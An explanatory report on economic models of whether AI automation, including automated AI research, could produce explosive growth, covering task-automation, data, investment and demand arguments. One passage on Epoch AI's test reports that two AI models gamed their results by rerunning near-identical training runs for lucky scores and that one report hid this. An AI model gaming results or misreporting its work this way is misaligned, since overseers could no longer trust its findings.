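A formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's review helps explain the result. Output is proportional to (1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ)), where *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula assumes that AI supplies the other tasks without limit and that displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. The table shows how far output would rise from its level at 10 percent automation if ordinary capital grew in line with output.

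| Tasks AI can do | Output multiplied by, with GATE's defaults | If displaced workers never find other work | If σ is 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 16 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 264 | 29 | 23 |

Automating later tasks adds more to output than automating earlier ones because each removes part of a tighter bottleneck. In the default case, raising the share of tasks automated from 30 to 50 percent multiplies output by 2.3, and raising it from 50 to 70 percent multiplies output by 3.7.

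These are rises in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. Raising automation from 10 to 30 percent nearly doubles output in the default case. If that takes three years, growth averages 24 percent a year. Over ten years it averages 6.6 percent, and over 20 years 3.2 percent. The finding of 20 percent growth at 30 percent automation therefore holds only if this increase in automation happens within a few years.

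Potlogea and Ho tested three features that dampen the results:

- Investors expect to gain only a tenth of the true benefit from AI research, since much of it goes to others.
- Investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three features turned on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peaks. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation. The third feature is unrealistically harsh, because some displaced workers would find other jobs. None of the three accounts for the cost of robots or the time firms need to adopt AI that already works.

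### Growth of 23 percent in 2027

Two of the default results are hard to believe. The first is growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The second is that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output and 33 times what the five largest technology investors were forecast to spend in 2026.

The investment figure is so high because full automation would be so valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all the work they are paid for. Ignoring interest and risk, it would be worth spending $25 trillion to bring full automation forward by six months. Unlike real investors, the planner in the model can also be sure that automation will work.

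Lowering the expected gains from research barely changes the 2025 figure. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowers it to about 15 percent of world output, which is still many times actual spending. Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations for the gap, such as fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors' tendency to expect the future to resemble the past. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

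They nonetheless treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, before counting the harm AI might do. That inference is weak because the investment figure depends on a guess about how much computing full automation needs, and investors who disagree with the figure have their own money at stake. The projected growth in 2027 is not separate evidence, because it comes from the same enormous investment. If the world spends a small fraction of that amount, automation takes longer and the same gain in output is spread over more years, so the growth rate is lower.

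Potlogea and Ho conclude, more modestly, that it is a mistake to be almost certain either that explosive growth will happen this century or that it won't. They are especially puzzled by economists who confidently rule it out. The table gives them some support, because the eventual gain is large even under the less favourable assumptions, but it does not support any particular date.

Some critics think the model is too cautious. GATE leaves out improvements in general technology, so AI in the model can increase the number of workers but cannot discover a better battery or drug. Growth therefore tends to level off after full automation instead of accelerating without limit. AI in the model also cannot rapidly improve its own software while the rest of the economy stays much the same.

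### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's review covers nine reasons why AI that could replace most workers might still not produce explosive growth. They rate five of them "unlikely" to prevent it, which means a probability of 10 to 33 percent each:

- Governments might restrict AI.
- Land, energy or another scarce input might run short.
- Automation might take many decades.
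- Developers might fail to make AI reliable enough to work without supervision.
- Official statistics might miss the growth.

They rate the other four "very unlikely", or 1 to 10 percent each: that research might be harder than expected, that people might insist on human-made goods and services, that earlier technologies did not speed up growth, and that the laws of physics set limits.

The closest historical parallel Erdil and Besiroglu offer for AI regulation is England's attempt to stop its industrial technology from spreading abroad. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out anyway. The parallel is imperfect because large AI training runs need huge data centres, which are easier to find than a blueprint. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this advantage for regulators to fade as better software lowers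 the cost of training.

On scarce inputs, they calculate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could expand almost 70-fold before it covered all habitable land. If output grew 30 percent a year with no improvement in efficiency, it would reach the land limit in 16 years and the energy limit in 26. That leaves room for a period of explosive growth. But the practical limits would come sooner, because building on all habitable land would leave no room for farms and forests.

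Demand for human work also has to be very strong to stop explosive growth. If people would accept only humans for a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one-third, output could still rise eightfold by Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, as much as in eight years of 30 percent growth. Over 40 years, the same rise would add only about 5 percent a year, so slow automation is the more serious objection to predictions of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think automation could take about 30 to 40 years at most.

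Suppose the five "unlikely" objections each had a 20 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, and the other four had 5 percent each. If all nine were independent, the chance that none would prevent it would be only 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. For instance, if many AI systems working together are very good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives, and that a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonable. They don't calculate how closely the objections are linked, so the increase from 27 percent to "about as likely as not" depends on their judgement.

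### When data is scarce

GATE also assumes that developers can always get enough training data. That is doubtful for work such as surgery or plumbing, where much of the skill is never recorded online. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia instead model automation as depending on data. In their model, each task produces data when people or machines do it, and more data makes machines better at that task. Driverless cars, for example, record the roads they drive on.

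Adding data raises machine productivity by diminishing amounts, because productivity is proportional to *D*^η, where *D* is the amount of data and η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.2, as in one of Farboodi and colleagues' simulations, doubling the data makes machines 15 percent more productive.

If the stock of capital is fixed, data alone automates tasks slowly. The share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to *t*^(−η/(1−η)), where *t* is time. When η is 0.2, that share halves each time *t* grows 16-fold. If people still did 10 percent of tasks after ten years, for example, they would do 5 percent after 160 years.

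Capital alone cannot produce runaway growth either. If machines never improve, a dollar of capital produces at most a fixed amount, so, by the earlier formula, growth can be fast but cannot keep accelerating.

When both can grow, more capital produces more output and therefore more data, the data raises *v*, and a higher *v* leads to more capital. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output then becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are hard to substitute, extra data helps very little and capital wears out quickly. Wages stagnate in the long run.

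The date could still be far away. If data and capital grow at the same rate and depreciation is negligible, it arrives after about 1/(η × initial growth) years. With an η of 0.2, that is about 17 years if growth starts at 30 percent and 250 years if it starts at 2 percent.

The proof also requires data to keep improving machines without limit, and it assumes that every producer can use all the data for a task free of charge. Real companies guard their data, which would slow the loop. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that they make a substantial assumption by treating a model's accuracy on its training data as a measure of its economic productivity.

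Data from one kind of work may also be of little use for another. Farboodi and colleagues consider a "core" of tasks, such as programming, that produce plenty of data useful to one another but little that helps with the rest of the economy. As machines get better at the core tasks, those tasks attract more of the available capital. When capital is limited, faster progress in programming can therefore delay automation everywhere else.

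## When AI automates research: the model of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek

AI can also raise growth by doing research, including research on AI. This has only a small effect in the Anthropic Institute's model, and GATE covers only research on chips and software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, centre their model on automated research. They ask how much work AI must take over before growth becomes "explosive", by which they mean hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity at a finite date (a singularity).

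### Why self-improvement can slow down

Whether Good's chain of self-improving machines would speed up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Growth economists describe this with an equation for producing ideas:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R* ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of a technology, *R* is the research effort that goes into it, and *k* is a constant. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. Each time *A* doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 2^β times as much research. The model uses three estimates of β, which come from earlier studies:

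| Field | β | Research needed for the same growth rate after *A* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| AI software | about 1 | 2 times as much |
| Research in general | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much |

Suppose AI does all the research on its own software, using a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(1−β). Progress slows if β is above 1, even though the researchers keep improving themselves, and accelerates to infinity if β is below 1.

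*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, notes that the computing needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which means efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The next table starts from that rate and shows how far software would improve on its own.

| Years after full automation | Efficiency if β is 1.2 | If β is 1 | If β is 0.8 |
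|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |
| 5 | 41 | 243 | infinite since year 4.6 |

An estimate of "about 1" therefore leaves the most important question open. Software becomes 41 times as efficient in five years even in the slowest case, but its progress is slowing by then.

The starting speed also matters. In this simple case, efficiency becomes infinite after 1/((1 − β) × initial growth rate) years. With a β of 0.8, this takes less than five years for a technology that initially improves threefold a year, and a century for one that initially improves 5 percent a year.

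### Three links in the model

Davidson and colleagues start with the technological feedback loop, in which research in one field helps research in another. Better chips let developers run more AI researchers, which can improve both chips and software. Better software has the same effect because each chip then does more work.

An economic feedback loop runs alongside it. Higher output pays for more chips and more research, which raise output again.

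Both loops are weak while people do nearly all the work. Automation strengthens them because investment can increase AI labour but not human labour. In the model, AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each chip and by the efficiency of the software.

Suppose AI does 10 percent of the tasks in every field, and AI labour rises by 1 percent. In the basic version of the model, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, research effort in each field rises by 0.1 percent. The eventual effects are:

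- **Software** becomes 0.1 percent more efficient (0.1 ÷ 1).
- **Chips** become 0.5 percent more powerful (0.1 ÷ 0.2).
- **General technology** improves by 0.03 percent (0.1 ÷ 3.1). Once capital has grown in line with output, this raises output by 0.05 percent.
- **Production** rises by another 0.1 percent because AI also does a tenth of the tasks there.

Chip purchases rise in proportion to output, so all four effects increase AI labour. Together they add 0.75 percent. That increase leads to another 0.57 percent, and so on, until the original 1 percent has grown to about 4 percent. Each round is smaller than the one before, so growth does not explode.

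### The explosion condition

Growth explodes when each round is larger than the one before. For the four fields above, that happens when:

*s*/β₁ + *h*/β₂ + *g*/(*w* × β₃) + *p* > 1

- *s*, *h* and *g* are the shares of tasks that AI does in software research, hardware (chip) research and general research.
- *p* is the share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services.
- β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the diminishing returns in software, hardware and general research.
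- *w* is labour's share of income, about 0.6.

With the estimates above, the condition becomes *s* + 5*h* + 0.54*g* + *p* > 1. The thresholds in the next table follow by division.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Calculation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 1 ÷ 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 ÷ 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 1 ÷ 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

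Automating general research alone would not be enough, since its term can never exceed 0.54. In their literature review, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

Growth also rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate. At that level the sum is 0.6, and the loops multiply an initial gain by 2.5. At 12 percent, they multiply it by about ten.

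Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the 7.54, so the 13 percent threshold depends mainly on the very low β for chips. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with a β of 1, the threshold would rise to 28 percent. That could happen as chips approach physical limits, but it is hard to predict from past progress when it would.

### A singularity in six years

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other field. The sum is then 1 + 0.05 × 6.54, or 1.33, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

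Growth in the number of chips explains much of the speed. When β is 1 and AI does all the research, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to the available computing power. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or risen 3.3-fold each year. If software efficiency triples in a year with today's chips, it would rise about 37-fold in a year with 3.3 times as many (3^3.3). With the 5 percent automation elsewhere, AI also speeds up the supply of chips, which in turn speeds up software progress.

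The six years begin when AI can do all software research, which it cannot do yet. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system could do all software research, and AI did 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, the simulation would put the singularity before spring 2034.

As on any hyperbolic path, some limit missing from the equations would stop the acceleration before growth became infinite. The simulation cannot show which limit that would be or how far AI would get before reaching it. Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

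The simulation is also a poor guide to GDP. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks in production, multiplying AI labour by ten directly raises output by 12 percent (10^0.05), and multiplying it by a million only doubles output. AI could therefore improve enormously while incomes rose much more slowly.

### Why Korinek's two models disagree

Korinek co-wrote both this model and the Anthropic Institute's, and worked on this one at the University of Virginia before moving to the Institute. The two models' results for research differ greatly even when AI does the same amount of work. In the Institute's extreme scenario, machines take on 27 percent of all tasks by 2030. Putting that share into every term of the explosion condition gives a sum of 2, far above the threshold.

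The main difference is that the Institute's model has a single field of research, with the high β of research in general, and the ideas from that research do not improve chips or AI. It therefore lacks the two largest terms in the explosion condition. It also assumes that tasks are harder to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1, and it stops in 2030, before a slow-building feedback loop could have much effect.

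The two results are compatible, because the Institute's model estimates how AI of a given ability would affect the economy, while this one estimates how fast that ability might grow. Korinek and colleagues say the effect of research on AI's own progress deserves further study.

### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Davidson and colleagues calculate the thresholds using an elasticity of substitution of 1, so in their model enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. They call this a simplifying assumption and believe that bottlenecks are important.

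Recent data suggest that an elasticity of 1 is too high. In mid-2026 AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of American work, and token use was growing about tenfold a year. If half of that work was automated and the elasticity was 1, the extra AI labour would have added about 1 percentage point a year to growth, even without any new capital outside AI (0.6 × 0.007 × 2.3, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). The earlier estimate for AI's *total* contribution to TFP by mid-2026 was only 0.25 percent. The comparison is rough because some of the extra tokens went into longer reasoning instead of more work.

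With a lower elasticity, AI's share of the value of research falls as AI labour becomes more plentiful. Suppose AI accounts for 20 percent of the value of chip research, just enough for an explosion, and the elasticity is 0.5. If AI labour increases tenfold and AI takes over no new tasks, its share falls to 2.4 percent, and the chip term in the explosion condition falls from 1 to 0.12.

Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The weak-link formula from the Jones and Tonetti model gives the required speed. Let *f* be the share of tasks AI does and σ the elasticity of substitution. AI keeps its share of the value if:

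growth of *f*/(1 − *f*) ≥ (1 − σ) × (growth of AI labour − growth of human labour)

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and AI does 20 percent of tasks at the start. If AI labour grows tenfold a year while human labour stays the same, the ratio *f*/(1 − *f*) must rise 3.2-fold a year. AI would have to do 44 percent of tasks after one year, 71 percent after two and 89 percent after three. In the first year, it would have to automate about 30 percent of the tasks that people still did. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti estimate that American firms have automated about 1.7 percent of remaining human tasks a year since 1950.

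If AI labour grew by 10 percent a year, AI would need to take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. That is slower than tasks have been automated in the past, so the historical pace would be enough. But an explosion needs automation to accelerate too. This is more plausible in software research than in the whole economy, because AI is advancing quickly in software and one laboratory can reorganise its own work.

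### How hard is AI software to improve?

The estimate of β for software depends on what counts as research effort. When a technology improves at a steady rate, β equals the logarithmic growth rate of research effort divided by that of the technology. If research effort and software efficiency both tripled every year, β would be 1. If effort grew by 50 percent a year while efficiency still tripled, β would be 0.37, and AI could set off an explosion by doing 37 percent of software research.

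People and computing power have both contributed to past progress, but the stock of chips has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Counting both therefore gives a higher estimate of β than counting only people. Because the two grew together, their effects are hard to separate in past data.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop alone about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress, the loop through better chip technology 65 percent, and the loop through producing more chips 80 percent. These figures are not independent support for the model, because Davidson works at Forethought and the piece draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden. The chip figures are also more cautious than the thresholds suggest.

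The six-year scenario does not require β to be exactly 1. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, the sum stays above 1 as long as β for software is below about 1.5. But the closer β is to 1.5, the longer growth would take to accelerate.

### When experiments need scarce chips

Researchers train models to test ideas for improving AI, and this training uses a great deal of computing power. Even a million AI researchers would make little progress if they had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

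Suppose AI researchers and experiments each account for half of software research, so that research effort, *R*, is proportional to the square root of AI labour times the square root of the number of chips. Suppose also that more efficient software adds AI researchers but not experiments. Doubling efficiency then raises research effort by only 41 percent. With a β of 1, effort would need to double to keep progress going at the same rate, so even complete automation of software research would not cause an explosion by itself.

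This also changes the six-year scenario. A 1 percent increase in computing power eventually makes software 2 percent more efficient, so AI labour rises by 3 percent. With 5 percent automation in the other fields, that adds 0.98 percent to computing power (3 × 0.05 × 6.54). Each round is now slightly smaller than the last, so growth no longer explodes.

The example may overstate the obstacle, because better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and good researchers waste fewer experiments. But treating experiments as a weak link would make the obstacle larger, because extra researchers could then do little to make up for a shortage of chips.

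Evidence from inside OpenAI suggests computing power is already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59 percent. Use for other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI calls computing a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

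### How much AI research can AI do?

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference.

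The 46 percent cannot be used as the value of *s* in the explosion condition, because it covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over. Agents still often needed help on longer tasks. According to OpenAI, from roughly February to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

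Some human work has nonetheless disappeared. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, as weak-link models predict.

If AI already did half of all software research and 1.4 percent of the tasks in every other field, the sum in the explosion condition would be 0.59, well below the threshold of 1. If AI also did 10 percent of chip research, the sum would be just above 1. OpenAI's figures do not cover chip research, where automation counts five times as much as in software research.

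AI looks more capable on benchmarks than in office work. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projected horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are often messier and less clearly specified than test questions. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

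None of these measures shows whether AI can find an important new idea and make it work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's test of this ability. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a model. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that people had recently published and neither model had seen. SDPO lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

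Neither AI model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure was 15 percent. The method also seemed to copy existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's report did not mention the repeated runs. A laboratory that relied on such models would have to check every finding, which would take human time and computing power. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had a program to check each step, but no such program exists for checking a new training method.

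Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better but still could not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both thinking of ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

This was one task, and it was demanding because SDPO is a human idea that worked, while many human research projects fail. The six-year scenario requires AI to do all software research, and the result is good evidence that the models available in autumn 2026 could not. It is much weaker evidence about the models of 2028, because progress has been very fast and, according to Owen and Bye, recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

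## Do the assumptions behind double-digit growth hold?

Automated research is also one of five assumptions that Moll and Imas say must all hold for growth to exceed 10 percent a year within 10 to 15 years. The other four are that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy, that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, that firms invest and find buyers for the extra output, and that AI-driven cyber attacks don't destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, and they accept that in a textbook growth model, such abilities can produce double-digit growth. But they doubt that the real economy will meet the model's conditions in time.

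### How fast automation would have to be

An economy that grows by 10 percent a year for 15 years becomes 4.2 times as large. Growth of 2 percent would make it 1.35 times as large, so AI would have to multiply output by a further 3.1. The formula for partial automation in Erdil and Besiroglu's review implies that AI would have to do at least 37 percent of all tasks if GATE's elasticity between tasks is right, or 55 percent if Jones and Tonetti's is. In mid-2026 AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of American work. To reach those shares in 15 years, firms would have to give AI 3 to 5 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, on top of the roughly 1.7 percent that they have automated each year since 1950.

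These are minimum figures, because the formula assumes that AI work is unlimited, new capital is plentiful and displaced workers move quickly into other jobs. A shorter burst could produce a single year of growth above 10 percent, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

Surveys give very different figures for how many firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that 18 percent did at the end of 2025. According to Gowder's summary of Allen's work, more than 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026. But American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 69 percent of businesses reported using AI.

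Part of the gap probably comes from firm size. In the Census survey, firms report whether they used AI in the last two weeks, and larger firms are more likely to say yes. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 14 of the small firms and 7 of the large ones use AI, only 21 percent of firms use it, but those firms employ 62 percent of the workers. A survey that reaches mostly large firms will therefore show far more adoption than one that also counts all the small ones.

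Both kinds of survey give little information about how much work AI does. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and called adoption "widespread but shallow". Carollo and colleagues also judge that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

One reason is the cost of fitting AI into a firm's own systems. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, separate this fixed cost from the cost of running the model. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million connecting AI to its claims system. The AI costs $1 per claim and replaces $6 of staff time, so the insurer recovers the $1 million after 200,000 claims. If the AI's cost falls to $0.10 per claim, the insurer still needs about 169,000 claims. Falling token prices therefore make little difference to a firm whose main expense is the fixed cost.

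Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, gave a similar explanation in a discussion at Harvard in September 2026 (赵, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). Large companies keep their data in separate systems, and a capable model is of little use until someone organises the data and supplies the context. McCrory nonetheless estimated that the AI models of the time, used as they were then, could raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points as they spread over a decade. That would be a very large effect, but growth would still be well below 10 percent.

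People who expect faster growth can reply that AI is increasingly able to remove the obstacles itself. According to McCrory, the length of the tasks that models can complete alone doubles every four to seven months. An agent that can rewrite half a million lines of code in 11 days can probably connect an insurer's databases, which would lower the fixed cost. This is the best argument for expecting AI to spread faster than electricity did, but it is weaker where regulation, liability or physical equipment causes the delay.

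They can also point out that double-digit growth has precedents, since several East Asian economies came close to it or exceeded it while catching up with richer countries. Those countries could copy factories and methods already in use elsewhere. A rich economy has no such example to follow, though once AI can do a job in one firm, other firms can copy that. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a sceptic notes that a decade of 20 percent growth would equal about 90 years of progress at the usual rate, and doubts that growth models are reliable so far outside experience.

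### Where spending goes when AI makes something cheap

The streaming service Deezer is a clear example of AI output that few people want. In October 2026 Deezer reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent. If that share still held, real listeners' streams of AI tracks would make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

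The figures reflect Deezer's policies as well as listeners' taste, because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. More listeners might play them if the service promoted them. But listeners have limited time, and a subscription costs the same whether the catalogue holds 100 million tracks or 200 million, so AI can double the number of songs without adding anything to GDP.

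GDP growth is an average of the growth in each product's output, weighted by the product's share of spending. Suppose half of all spending goes to products that AI makes, and the output of everything else grows by 1 percent a year. For GDP to grow by 10 percent, the output of the AI-made products must grow by 19 percent. If falling prices reduce their share of spending to a fifth, their output must grow by 46 percent instead. GDP growth can therefore slow even while the output of AI-made products accelerates.

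Lighting became a tiny part of the economy as it got cheaper. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas writes that lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and that the price had fallen 40,000-fold by the 1990s. People bought much more light, but far less than 40,000 times as much.

Moll and Imas list several places where the money might go instead: "messy" jobs, scarce physical inputs such as land, and "relational" goods such as live concerts, which people value partly because of who provides them. Owens (2026) reports in *Take the messy job* on a new book in which three economists argue that messiness protects a job from AI better than difficulty does. Imas predicts in *What will be scarce?* that a growing share of spending will go to relational goods, much as 40 percent of American workers once left farms for factories and offices.

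Such a shift would help employment but lower growth rates. A musician can charge more as audiences become richer, but the national accounts record higher ticket prices as inflation and count only more or better concerts as growth.

Music is a poor guide to most other work. Few customers care whether a person or a machine reconciled their accounts, and many would accept an AI tutor or doctor at a tenth of the price. Even if people insisted on humans for a quarter of all tasks, growth would be very fast if the eightfold rise in output that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated took only a few years. The second assumption therefore depends heavily on the first. Slower automation gives spending more time to shift toward things only people can provide, and it reduces the effect on growth in any one year.

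### The money going into data centres

Firms are investing. Wachter and Wachter compiled the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle and compared it with the American economy.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, five firms | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
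| As a share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The shares are approximate because the firms also spend abroad and on things unrelated to AI, such as warehouses. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s, so the AI boom is already much larger. But it is still small compared with the investment needed for the fastest projected growth. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario requires about $19 trillion of extra capital a year until 2030, 17 times the 2027 estimate.

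A growing part of the spending depends on borrowing and long commitments. Oracle expects revenue of $90 billion in its 2027 financial year, while Wachter and Wachter estimate its capital spending at $105 billion. Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to help cover the cost. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on large orders for computing from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two companies' revenue falls short of expectations, several of the largest investors would be affected at the same time.

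### What the investment implies about expected growth

Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer what the firms expect. If a company invests until the last dollar just pays for itself, its spending shows how productive it thinks its capital will be. In their model, AI firms want capital in proportion to the AI sector's productivity, and they want more if another jump in productivity seems likely. The return that investors demand also affects how much capital firms want, but it changes the amounts before and after a jump by the same factor. The calculation divides one amount by the other, so the return cancels out.

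When productivity rises, investment at first rises much more. Suppose a firm owns $100 million of servers and spends $20 million a year replacing a fifth of them. If the servers' productivity rises 2.7-fold, the firm wants $270 million of them. Reaching that in one year would cost $190 million, including the usual replacements, which is 9.5 times its normal spending. Wachter and Wachter infer the 2.7-fold rise in productivity from the sevenfold rise in investment between 2022 and 2027.

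This rise would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, making average growth about 3 percent a year instead of 2. To account for further advances, the paper assumes a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. In its most dramatic scenario, AI makes up 39 percent of the economy by 2030. The extra growth in that scenario is 58 percentage points according to the abstract, but about 40 according to the introduction. Average growth would be roughly 14 percent a year with the first figure and 10 percent with the second.

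Only the first jump comes from the investment data. The 50 percent figure represents complete uncertainty about whether the next advance will arrive, so the high scenarios are possible outcomes that investors may not expect. Even the first jump may be too large, because each company may be investing for fear of losing customers to the others, and revenue that one firm takes from another adds nothing to GDP. Wachter and Wachter also treat all the spending as real investment, although some of the recent increase reflects higher prices for memory chips and other parts. The method still shows that five well-informed companies are risking their own money on effects several times larger than Acemoglu's estimate.

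### Who would buy the output?

If AI takes over most jobs and wages collapse, firms might have few customers for what they could produce. Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where everyone lives on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers switch to harvesting coconuts, and everyone can be better off. Once machines harvest the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the owners have no reason to produce more than 200 items, even though their machines could supply 10,000.

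Imas then gives a numerical version. Workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. On average, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also make purchases worth 38 whatever their income. Output equals total spending:

output = basic purchases ÷ (1 − average share of each extra dollar spent)

This gives 38 ÷ 0.38, or 100. Suppose AI then cuts labour's share to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. Basic purchases rise only to 40, because people already have most of what they want, and average spending from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Output drops to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

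Output falls even if wages don't collapse completely. With a labour share of 45 percent, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the same formula gives an output of 82. The fall is so large because the formula assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. Once Imas adds investment, output can stay at 100 after wages collapse, but only if more than half of it is invested, compared with 15 percent before. If firms see no customers and interest rates can't fall far enough to persuade them to invest, output falls to about 37.

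People who expect fast growth can use this argument to support their view, because their models depend on that kind of saving. By the earlier formula for a fully automated economy, growth is about 2 percent a year when people invest a quarter of output and 9.5 percent when they invest half (0.50 × 0.29 − 0.05). The owners' savings would buy more machines and chips instead of consumer goods. This works only if investors continue to believe that someone will eventually want what the machines make.

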